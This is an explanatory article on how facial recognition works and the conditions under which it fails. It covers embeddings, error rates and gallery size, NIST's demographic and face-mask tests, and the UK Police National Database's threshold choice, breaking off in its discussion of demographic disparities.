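# Facial recognition systems and the unknown conditions under which they fail

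## How face recognition works, where it is used and what counts as an error

Facial recognition is the automated comparison of photographs of faces to check that somebody is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues began the work in the mid-1960s with a method that needed a person to mark points on every face by hand, and in 1973 Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system. After 2014 most developers replaced their hand-built methods with deep neural networks, programs that get their internal settings from very large numbers of example images. These systems are highly accurate on good photographs. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, states that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million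 people.

Accuracy drops steeply as photographs get worse, and police forces, border agencies and shops have run into errors that nobody predicted. A failure condition is a property of an image, a person, a gallery (the reference images that a system searches) or a setting for which the error rate is well above average. Blur, darkness and a turned head are familiar failure conditions, but no system in use comes with a complete list. Researchers might be able to predict which images and people a network will get wrong if they knew what information in a face image it depends on, but how far this is possible is an open question.

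### From photograph to decision

Suppose a shop's security camera has recorded a man's face and an investigator wants to know who he is. A detector first finds the face in the frame and marks a few landmarks on it. The software then rotates, crops and shrinks the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in the same positions in every image, a step called alignment. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which became the field's usual starting point, used five landmarks and an image of 112 by 112 pixels. The experiments in *ExpFace* (2025) use the same number of landmarks and image size.

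A phone photograph of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels has almost a thousand times as many pixels as that square. Shrinking an image to the square's size removes single hairs, skin pores, and many of the small scars and moles that a human examiner can use to tell identical twins apart. The network therefore works without much of the information about the man that the original image contained.

The network passes the square through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a non-linear function to the results. The last layer outputs a list of numbers, 512 of them in the two papers just named. This list is the embedding, which many vendors call a template.

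Comparing two embeddings takes little code. Vendors mostly keep their exact method secret, but the usual approach is to treat the two lists as arrows in a space of 512 dimensions and measure the distance or angle between them. A small angle gives a high similarity score. The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the developer or operator has chosen.

Developers choose their own scales for similarity scores, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100, and others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. The Partnership on AI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) also notes that a score from one product has no fixed meaning in another. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, the documentation for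 the company's face service, gives an expected false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 in a million at 0.6. Photographs of two strangers should therefore reach 0.6 about once in a million comparisons, which shows how far the scale is from a probability. These rates are theoretical and come from one dataset and one version of the model, and Microsoft warns that real ones may differ. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some British police forces also run live cameras at a threshold of 0.6, but Microsoft's rates can't be assumed to apply there because the police buy their software mainly from other companies.

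Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because a low score can come from images of two different people or from images of the same person when one is badly out of focus.

### What training rewards

Whether the network places two photographs of the man in the shop close together depends on how the developer trained it. Training requires many photographs with identity labels. The largest public set described in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) has 42 million images of 2 million people.

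At the outset the network's settings are random and its embeddings are worthless. The training software feeds in a labelled photograph, computes the embedding, and measures its angle to a set of reference directions, one for each person in the training set. Each reference direction serves as that person's centre. The software then computes a loss, a number that is large when the embedding lies far from the right centre or close to a wrong one, and shifts every setting in the network slightly in whichever direction makes the loss smaller. The centres shift too. On their main dataset Deng and colleagues repeated this step 180,000 times, with 512 images at each step. For a single image their loss is:

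loss = −log( A / (A + B) )

Here A = exp(s · cos(θ + m)), where θ is the angle between the embedding and the person's own centre, and B is the sum of exp(s · cos θⱼ) over the centres of everybody else. The loss is close to zero only when A is far larger than B, which happens when the image lies near its own centre and far from all the others. The constant s, set to 64, magnifies the differences between the cosines. The constant m is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, that deliberately makes the task harder. An image 30 degrees from its own centre is treated as if it were 59 degrees away, so training keeps tightening groups of images that the software can already tell apart. During training, the typical angle between an image and its own centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

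An older method, the triplet loss, uses two photographs of one person and one of somebody else instead of centres. It adjusts the network until the first photograph's embedding is closer to the second's than to the stranger's by at least a fixed margin. Both methods bring embeddings of the same person closer together and move those of different people further apart. After training, engineers discard any centres and keep the network, which can now produce embeddings of people who weren't in the training set.

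The loss contains angles and identity labels, but nothing about eyes, noses or skin. If some property of the pixels helps reduce the angle for the correct identity, training will strengthen the network's response to it, even if no engineer has named or noticed that property. Bledsoe's system in the 1960s instead compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, and anyone could work out what would spoil each one. A modern embedding mixes scars, expression, age and whatever else is visible into the same 512 numbers, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting features "highly discriminative but opaque". Some odd dependencies were discovered by accident. The National Academies mention false matches between people who wore similar thick-framed glasses or had prominent nostrils, though such effects differ between algorithms and are rarer in recent ones.

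### The main uses, and what the score does in each

Unlocking a phone is verification, a one-to-one comparison between the face at the camera and the owner's stored template. Many bank apps work the same way. Since a false match lets a stranger in, developers set the threshold high. The National Academies give a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as typical for access control. The high threshold also means the system sometimes rejects the rightful owner, who then has to type a PIN or wait for a code.

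At an automated passport gate the comparison is again one-to-one, and a traveller whose score is too low goes to an officer. Most people use these gates only a few times a year and have little practice at standing still and facing the camera, which adds to false rejections. Some airlines let passengers board without showing a document, which requires identification, a one-to-many search, though the gallery contains only the passengers on one flight.

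Retrospective police search starts from a probe image, a picture of the person police want to identify. It may come from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media, and the gallery usually consists of police photographs taken on arrest. The National Academies explain that operators in criminal investigations commonly set no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar gallery images, ranked by score, whether or not the person is in the gallery. A human reviewer then has to decide whether any of them shows the right person. British forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, by POST's count, and their national database holds over 16.5 million facial records. The current figure is above 300,000 searches a year, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a Biometric Update article on a 2026 inspection of the police.

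Live facial recognition searches the face of every person who passes a camera in a public place against a watchlist, a gallery of people the police want to find. If a match scores at or above the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Casinos run similar systems against lists of known cheats. Almost none of the people who walk past are on a list, so even a very low rate of false alerts can produce a steady number of them. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces there were using the technology, and the Home Office had announced plans to buy 40 more vans for it.

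An officer can also photograph somebody in the street and run the search from a phone. South Wales and Gwent police do this, and POST lists the Metropolitan Police as trialling it. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives the example of a 15-year-old whom officers believed to be missing and who would not give his name. The officer controls the photograph and can retake it, which is a clear advantage over footage from a ceiling camera, but a wrong result immediately affects the person standing there.

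These British galleries are small by world standards. India's Aadhaar identity system holds biometric data, including face images, on over 1.4 billion people. Kim and colleagues cite a report of a database with 50 billion faces.

### Error rates

In a one-to-one comparison, a system can accept images of two different people as the same person, or reject two images of the same person. Searches need separate measures because the correct result depends on whether the person in the probe image is in the gallery. A search is mated if the person is in the gallery and non-mated otherwise, in which case the system should return no candidates.

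| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Different-person pairs that the system accepts | All different-person pairs |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Same-person pairs that the system rejects | All same-person pairs |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold | All non-mated searches |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches that return the right person | All mated searches |

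Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and the FPIR, but it also raises the FNMR and lowers the TPIR. An operator can choose where to set the threshold, but reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires better software or better photographs. Some failures happen before the comparison, as when the detector finds no face or the image is too poor to yield a usable template.

When a system returns a candidate list without applying a threshold, its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by definition, because every search for a person who isn't in the database returns somebody. The chance of a wrong identification then depends on the reviewer. In an example from the National Academies, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces and looks through 50 of them has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of accepting at least one. In one test, only 7 of 57 trained forensic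 examiners judged all 20 pairs of frontal photographs correctly, even though they had three months to do it.

An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts are about 0.5% of all alerts. POST gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is consistent with dividing the same ten by all the faces that passed the cameras. Both figures are valid, but neither includes the wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

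### Why the size of the gallery matters

A search of a gallery with N images amounts to N comparisons, and each is an opportunity for a false match. If a single comparison of two strangers goes wrong with probability FMR, it goes right with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N go right with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

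At a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives an FPIR of about 16% for a gallery of 180,000 images, so roughly one in six searches for a person who is not in the gallery will still return somebody. With the same software and threshold, a gallery of 19 million images gives an FPIR of nearly 100%, with an average of 19 false matches per search. The formula can also be used to work out the false match rate from the chance of a false alert. The British government puts that chance, at worst, at 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 images, which corresponds to a false match rate of about 1 in 60 million.

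A hit in a large gallery can therefore be much less reliable than the FMR suggests. In 1,000 searches against the gallery of 180,000, with the right person present in 100 cases and a TPIR of 90%, the system would find the right person 90 times. In the 900 non-mated searches, it would return a stranger about 148 times, so most searches that produced a hit would have produced a wrong one. Calculating this proportion requires knowing how many of the people searched for were in the gallery, which an investigator seldom knows.

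Operators can hold the FPIR steady by raising the threshold as the gallery grows. On Microsoft's theoretical scale, a gallery a hundred times larger would need a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Raising the threshold causes more missed matches, and the increase is considerable when images are poor. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 strangers to the 202-person gallery of a surveillance video benchmark. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%. With the FPIR held at 0.01, the TPIR fell from 46.1% to 38.0%.

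Independence is only an approximation, and it can fail in either direction. All N comparisons share one probe. If that probe is severely overexposed or has very few pixels, its scores against many gallery images may rise together, and false matches will be concentrated in some searches and absent from others. In an extreme case, nine probes out of ten never cause a false match, and the remaining one has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The average is still one in a million, but the FPIR for 180,000 images is about 8%, half of what the formula gives. For 19 million images it is 10%, while the formula gives nearly 100%.

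Relatives in a gallery make false matches more likely. The National Academies point out that for unrelated people, the highest false score in a search rises only slowly as the gallery grows, much as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. But when testers placed a photograph of one woman among those of 12 million strangers and searched with a photograph of her sister, every algorithm ranked the woman first. A strict threshold could still have rejected her, because her score was lower than a true match would normally get. It would not reject an identical twin, and identical twins make up about 0.4% of US births. A false match rate measured on random pairs of strangers is therefore too low for a gallery that contains the probe's relatives, or many people of the same age, sex and ethnic origin. Some products also adjust their scores to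 the size of the gallery, and others search through an index instead of making every comparison, so their false positive identification rate has to be measured directly. The formula relating the two rates shows that gallery size matters, but it does not reliably predict the error rate for a particular database.

### Why nobody has a complete list of failure conditions

Partial lists of failure conditions exist. Microsoft, for example, warns its customers about faces smaller than 36 by 36 pixels, heads turned more than 35 degrees, backlighting, fringes that cover the eyebrows, eye patches, newly shaved beards, wide yawns, children and twins. The advice is useful but gives no error rates for any of these conditions. Microsoft also strongly recommends that buyers collect labelled images at their own site and measure the errors there before a large rollout, which suggests that the list is not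 enough.

Part of the difficulty comes from training, because a network that learns its own features has no specification like Bledsoe's 20 distances. For most systems in use, researchers can do little more than probe the network from outside, because vendors treat the architecture, loss function and training data as trade secrets. Outsiders often cannot find out whether a given kind of image or person was scarce in the training set. Vendors also rarely train on images from the place where the customer will put the camera.

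Conditions also occur in combination. The National Academies describe a trial in which testers placed a picture of a man convicted of the Boston Marathon bombing among 12 million mugshots, then searched for him with other photographs. One image from the scene was blurred and taken from an awkward viewpoint, with his chin covered, but every algorithm found him and ten ranked him first. Another image had blur, a downward view and a shadow, and no algorithm found him. Listing blur, viewpoint and shadow separately would not have predicted which image would fail. Ten conditions, each with three degrees of severity, make 59,049 combinations, and no tester has photographs of enough people in all of them.

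Test images often differ from the images operators work with. The leading models score above 99% on a popular benchmark that pairs frontal photographs with profile views, most of them well lit and sharp. Kim and colleagues report that on surveillance video, the best model ranks the right person first in about 73% of searches. Because the tasks also differ, the gap does not isolate the effect of image quality, but it does show that a high score on the easier test guarantees little about performance on the harder one. Kim and colleagues also observe that the surveillance images often lack facial detail altogether, so the models depend on cues such as beards and hair colour. A network may therefore depend on different information in bad images than in good ones, and tests on good images would not reveal this.

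Some errors are never found, because counting an error requires knowing who was in the picture. Laboratory testers know because they assembled the images. A police force searching with a frame from a security camera generally does not, and if no candidate looks right, it cannot tell a missed match from a search for someone who was never in the gallery. Wrongful arrests come to light more readily because the innocent person has good reason to contest them. Poor record-keeping makes errors even harder to count. The 2026 inspection found that British forces often lacked the management information to judge how well they used retrospective search, Biometric Update reports. Forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces audited the required number and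 ten audited more, while 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one, seven had appointed no auditor, and two had auditors who could not get into the database. Even a perfect audit of search records would miss some errors, because the records do not identify people who were never traced.

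## Standard tests by the US government, and the face masks of 2020

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the US government, tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities on millions of photographs from visa, border and police files. Because NIST knows who is in each photograph, it can easily count the errors. When people in many countries began to wear face masks in 2020, NIST had 89 algorithms whose developers had not expected a test on masked faces, so it could measure how a new condition affected finished software.

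### How NIST runs its tests

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, explain that in all NIST evaluations the software's settings stay fixed and nobody trains or tunes it on the test images. The testers feed in photographs, collect the similarity scores and check the outcome against the known identities, but do not examine how the network arrives at a score.

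The programme runs all year round, and each developer can submit a new version at most once every four months. It was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). NIST tests algorithms, not the finished products that companies build around them. A company's name is not a reliable guide to accuracy, because one developer's algorithms can differ a great deal. NIST (2020) reported that one algorithm from the Japanese company NEC prepared templates much faster than another of its algorithms, but missed twenty times as many matches.

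The one-to-one test currently has six scenarios. Two compare mugshots, and one of these uses only mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. Three others compare a visa photograph with a picture from a border crossing, two border pictures, or a border picture with one from an unsupervised kiosk. The sixth uses visa and border images with the head turned at least 45 degrees to the side. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's commentary on the results, adds that some of the border and kiosk images contain more than one face.

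The galleries for one-to-many searches hold up to 12 million people in the mugshot tests and 16 million in one of the border tests. NIST scores these searches in two ways. The first uses no threshold, as is common in criminal investigations, and the algorithm succeeds if it ranks the right person first. The second also requires the right person to score above a high threshold. The second method suits what Grother, who leads much of this work at NIST, calls "lights out" operation, in which the system decides without a human reviewer.

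In April 2025, NEC had the lowest error rate for searches of a gallery of 12 million mugshots, at 0.07%, or seven searches in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot tests in NIST's latest results. It also claimed over 40% fewer errors than its own 2025 entry when searching with border pictures. The announcement gives rankings but no error rates, so it does not show how much the lowest error rate has changed since NEC's result.

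NIST's one-to-one results of March 2026 cover more than 350 algorithms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold for a false match rate of one in a million and compares how many genuine pairs the algorithms reject. Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked highest on pairs of border pictures, where it came 112th with a false non-match rate of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. More than a hundred algorithms therefore rejected less than 1.08% of genuine pairs in that test.

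NIST (2019) attributed the remaining errors in one-to-many searches largely to ageing over many years, facial injury and poor image quality. It also found that, for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. A count of correct first places hides this weakness. Such a search succeeds when a human reviews the candidates, but it may miss the person when the system returns only matches above a high threshold.

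### The demographic study of 2019

An average error rate over millions of image pairs can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured those differences for 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings into the United States. All the files gave age and sex, but only the mugshot files gave race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with a history of little long-distance immigration.

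They used the same threshold for everybody and counted the errors in each group. Most systems in operation have a fixed threshold because, according to a set of NIST slides, they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. If strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that instead report each group's false negatives at the same false positive rate. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, and it hides the differences in false positives that a real system would produce.

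False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by less than a factor of three. On the photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. On American mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for African Americans and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

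Suppose the false match rate is one in a million within group A and 100 times higher, one in 10,000, within group B, and each search compares a person with 10,000 strangers from their own group. If the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate is about 1% for group A and 63% for group B. Real galleries contain a mix of groups, which reduces the difference.

In 2019, NIST also measured group differences in actual searches, using 1.6 million FBI mugshots. It found higher false positive rates for African American women, but some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives.

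*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, emphasized such exceptions. It looked at the 17 most accurate algorithms, with thresholds that gave white men a false positive rate of 0.01%. More than half of the algorithms had rates of 0.03% or less for black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven top algorithms had no differences between these four groups. These results show that the factor of 100 does not apply to every product. But 0.03% is still three times 0.01%, and the four groups do not include black women, whose rates ITIF reports separately. Because results vary so much between algorithms, a buyer needs the figures for a specific one and can learn little from a general verdict on "facial recognition".

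The study did not investigate causes. Grother mentioned training data as one possible explanation, because some algorithms from Asian developers lacked the large gap in error rates between Asian and white faces.

### Why missed matches depend on the photography

NIST publishes its current results by demographic group on the page *FRTE Demographics*, which has a table of one-to-one algorithms last updated in March 2025. To measure false positives, NIST compares high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The table lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rate among 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes) and the ratio of the two rates.

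Other columns compare whole categories, such as East Asia with Eastern Europe, or women with men. The East Asian figure is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) of ten ratios, one for each combination of age group and sex. This keeps one extreme ratio from dominating, but it can also hide that ratio. If nine of the ten were 1 and the last were 100, the geometric mean would be only about 1.6. To see whether some group fares very badly, a reader also has to look at the highest rate.

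The false negative part of the table uses different photographs. The testers compare medium-quality pictures taken at airport immigration desks with good reference portraits. They set the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and report the lowest and highest false non-match rates by region of birth.

NIST explains the two kinds of error separately. It attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, which is present even in flawless photographs. An algorithm can also give higher similarity scores to a group that was scarce in its training images. Reflections can cause false positives too, but only in some algorithms.

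False negatives have more to do with the camera, because bad photography can easily make two pictures of one person look different. Too little light underexposes dark skin, and too much overexposes fair skin. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short travellers, it photographs their faces from below or above. Bad exposure or a bad angle can raise the false negative rate of a whole group even if the algorithm works equally well on good portraits of everyone.

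The 2019 study contains some evidence for this account. On mugshots, false negatives were more frequent for Asian people and American Indians than for white people and African Americans, who had the lowest rates. On border pictures, they were generally more frequent for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to give good images across races, while the border pictures fell short of the usual standards. But the two collections also contain different people, and African Americans arrested in the United States are not a sample of travellers from Africa, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera. It does show that an operator cannot assume a ranking of groups by false negatives on one set of photographs will hold for another.

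An operator can reduce such false negatives with better lighting and a camera that adjusts to a person's height, but better photographs will not remove the differences in false positives, because NIST measured those on high-quality portraits.

### Masks, a condition that earlier tests had not covered

When Ngan and colleagues published their first results on masks in July 2020, they knew of no other large, independent and public test of masked faces. They also had no large collection of photographs of people in masks, so they used software to draw masks on border photographs. These were the probe images, and the reference images were unmasked photographs from immigration applications. This imitates a border gate comparing a masked traveller with an old passport photograph. The full test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

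Without masks, the most accurate of the 89 algorithms rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs, at a threshold that accepted no more than one impostor in 100,000. With the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face, the best algorithms rejected about 5%. For 10,000 travellers at a gate, false rejections would rise from about 30 to 500. Some other algorithms that had rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs without masks rejected between 20% and 50% with them. A buyer could not have predicted these failures from an algorithm's good results on ordinary photographs.

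A rejected traveller can usually try again, and a second attempt often works if the first failed because of a bad pose or poor light. If the traveller is wearing a mask, the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

The more of the nose a mask covered, the more errors it caused. The table shows the factor by which the median algorithm's false non-match rate rose, for the July 2020 algorithms and for those that developers submitted after mid-March 2020.

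| Position of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Over the nose in the usual way | about 25 times | about 20 times |
| Up to near the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |

A mask in the lowest position doesn't protect against a virus, but NIST included that position because an operator might ask people to pull the mask down for a moment. Judging by the figures, this would probably remove much of the problem. Mask shape also mattered in the July test, where masks as wide as the face caused about twice as many false non-matches as rounder ones, which usually leave more of the face uncovered.

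Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues state that they do not know why. Black and blue masks of the same shape hide the same parts of the face. Software drew both on finished photographs, so the colour could not have changed the lighting of the eyes and forehead either. The difference must come from how the algorithms handle the pixels of the mask itself. The false negative rates include cases in which an algorithm failed to find the face or misplaced its landmarks, and mask colour also changed how often some algorithms failed to produce a template. Colour may have affected the embedding too, but a closed-box test cannot separate that effect from failures at the earlier steps.

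False non-matches rose steeply, while false matches mostly fell, usually by less than a factor of two. Both changes would be expected if a mask in one of the two pictures lowers nearly all similarity scores, because more pairs then fall below the threshold, whether they show the same person or strangers. The July report concluded that masks did not make verification less secure against impostors.

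### Algorithms from later in 2020

Four months later the same three researchers published a second report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), which added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. NIST did not know which developers had adapted their algorithms to masks, but the results suggested that several had. The median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than for pre-pandemic algorithms, and some developers had cut their rates by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms now rejected between 2.4% and 5% of masked travellers, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of unmasked ones. Their accuracy on masked faces was about the same as that of the leading mid-2017 algorithms on unmasked faces. But some new algorithms that did well on ordinary photographs still rejected 10% to 40% of masked faces.

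The second test also included red and white masks. Many algorithms made more errors with black or red masks than with light blue or white ones, and again the researchers could not say why.

The most important addition was a test with masks on both pictures. It simulated an airport that photographs a passenger in a mask at check-in and compares that picture with later ones in which the passenger still wears the mask. At the same threshold, most algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often as with one masked picture or none. If the operator had set that threshold for one false match in 100,000, the actual rate would have been between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine pairs than when only the new picture showed a mask.

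Both changes are consistent with masks in both pictures making them more alike, whoever is wearing them. An algorithm may treat the mask as part of the face, or the covered pictures may contain less information for telling two people apart. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations. Digital masks of a single plain colour may also resemble each other more than real masks do, in which case the test would overstate the effect.

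Two algorithms, from Idemia and the Chinese company Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate in every combination, so the problem was avoidable. Ngan and colleagues sketch one possible solution. The software first detects whether a picture contains a mask. It always computes a template from the region around the eyes, and if there is no mask, it also computes one from the whole face. It compares two pictures by their whole-face templates if both are unmasked, and by their eye-region templates otherwise.

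In March 2020 it was easy to predict that covering most of a face would cause more rejections, but much harder to predict which algorithms would reject 5% and which 50%, or that black masks would reduce accuracy more than blue ones. The July finding about security was correct when one picture showed a mask but not when both did, which nobody knew until NIST ran the second test.

NIST continued testing masked images after 2020. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification* counts 319 entries in the masked results as of March 2023 and places the company's own algorithm among the most accurate 3%. That rank does not show how many masked travellers the software would reject. NIST still lists face masks among its evaluation projects, but none of the six scenarios in the current one-to-one results uses masked images.

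### Causes, other images and the operator's own cameras

A closed-box test measures how often an algorithm errs on a particular kind of photograph at a particular threshold. With millions of images, testers can measure error rates as low as one in a million. They can also compare hundreds of algorithms fairly by running them all on the same photographs, and they can add digital masks to the photographs to change one property while keeping everything else the same.

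NIST states that its main one-to-many report does not address whether recognition fails because of the image or the person. The report also leaves out automated border gates with their human staff, the accuracy of forensic examiners, and faces in video. NIST has tested video separately, most recently in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). The 2019 demographic study used no surveillance footage or pictures from social media, so the factors of 10 to 100 it reported do not describe a search with a frame from a shop's ceiling camera.

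The choice of images strongly affects accuracy in NIST's one-to-one tests. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when one picture was carefully posed and the other was a visa photograph, but none were when one picture was unposed and the other came from a kiosk. Even a small clean-up of a collection can alter the results. The one-to-many set once contained images that were mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. NIST (2021) reported that correcting for these lowered the false negative rates of all algorithms. It also reversed a comparison between galleries, so that those with only a recent photograph of each person now gave more accurate results than those that combined all the photographs of a person's lifetime.

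An operator's own cameras can add errors that no test on stored photographs will reveal. Ngan and colleagues point out that many cameras set their exposure automatically. Because a dark mask reflects little light, the camera may brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes. A white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras also use a face detector to focus, and may fail to focus on a masked face. Tests with digital masks miss these effects because software adds the mask after the picture is taken. Both mask reports therefore recommend, as Microsoft does, that operators test on their own pictures, in this case with people wearing real masks.

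## The UK Police National Database and its choice of threshold

British police forces share a national collection of custody photographs, the pictures officers take of people they arrest. In 2024 a government-commissioned test found that the software for searching it produced far more false candidates for some groups than for others. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell by three quarters. Within weeks they lowered it again. The test had used much better photographs than the ones police usually search with, so they could not use it to estimate how many of the lost matches were real.

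### The search tool and its upgrade in 2021

The Police National Database went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test dates the database's facial search to 2013, while Wilding and Boffey's news article *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* gives 2014 as the year it became available to forces.

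An investigator sends an image to a trained operator, who runs the search and looks through the candidates. If the operator thinks one is the right person, the investigator reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The result counts as intelligence, not as evidence of identity. The software has two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold. Many criminal investigators elsewhere search without a threshold, but the British police set one, so some of their searches return no candidates.

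In 2021 the Home Office upgraded the search, which now uses an algorithm from the company Cognitec. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests a year later found seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The department therefore had signs of the problem two years before police chiefs were warned.

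### The laboratory's test

In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, whose *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design. The probe images showed 401 volunteers who had posed in 2022 for a test of a different algorithm. Most were actors and extras from agencies, and the rest were police cadets under 18. The images were custody-style portraits, phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, snapshots from a digital camera, and selfies.

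The gallery contained about 180,000 "filler" images, which were custody photographs of some 116,000 people from the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory balanced them, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). It added one custody-style portrait of each volunteer and ran 3,513 mated searches with the volunteers' other pictures. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, it removed the volunteer's own portrait from the gallery, so any candidate returned was a false match.

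With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two of the others and could not extract any features from the picture in the last. But without a threshold, every non-mated search also returns somebody. The next table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | FPIR (non-mated searches) | TPIR (mated searches) |
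|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

On these photographs, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds 8 more people in every 1,000 mated searches but adds about 300 false results in every 1,000 non-mated searches. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false results and misses only 16 more people in every 1,000 mated searches.

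### A failure condition inside the average

An FPIR of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 sounds tolerable, but almost none of the false positives came from searches for white people.

| FPIR at threshold | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
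| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Splitting the results only by sex (3.8% for women and 1.5% for men) or only by ethnicity (5.5% for Black people) hides these differences. The rate also differed by age: it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory did not publish age results within each ethnic group, but if young Black women also had more false positives than older ones, their rate was above 9.9%.

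As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the disparity between Black and white women shrinks when measured as a ratio but grows when measured as a difference. The rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women at 0.80 and not quite five times at 0.70, while the difference between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. For the people whose pictures come up in the searches, the difference is the better guide because it is proportional to the number of extra false results.

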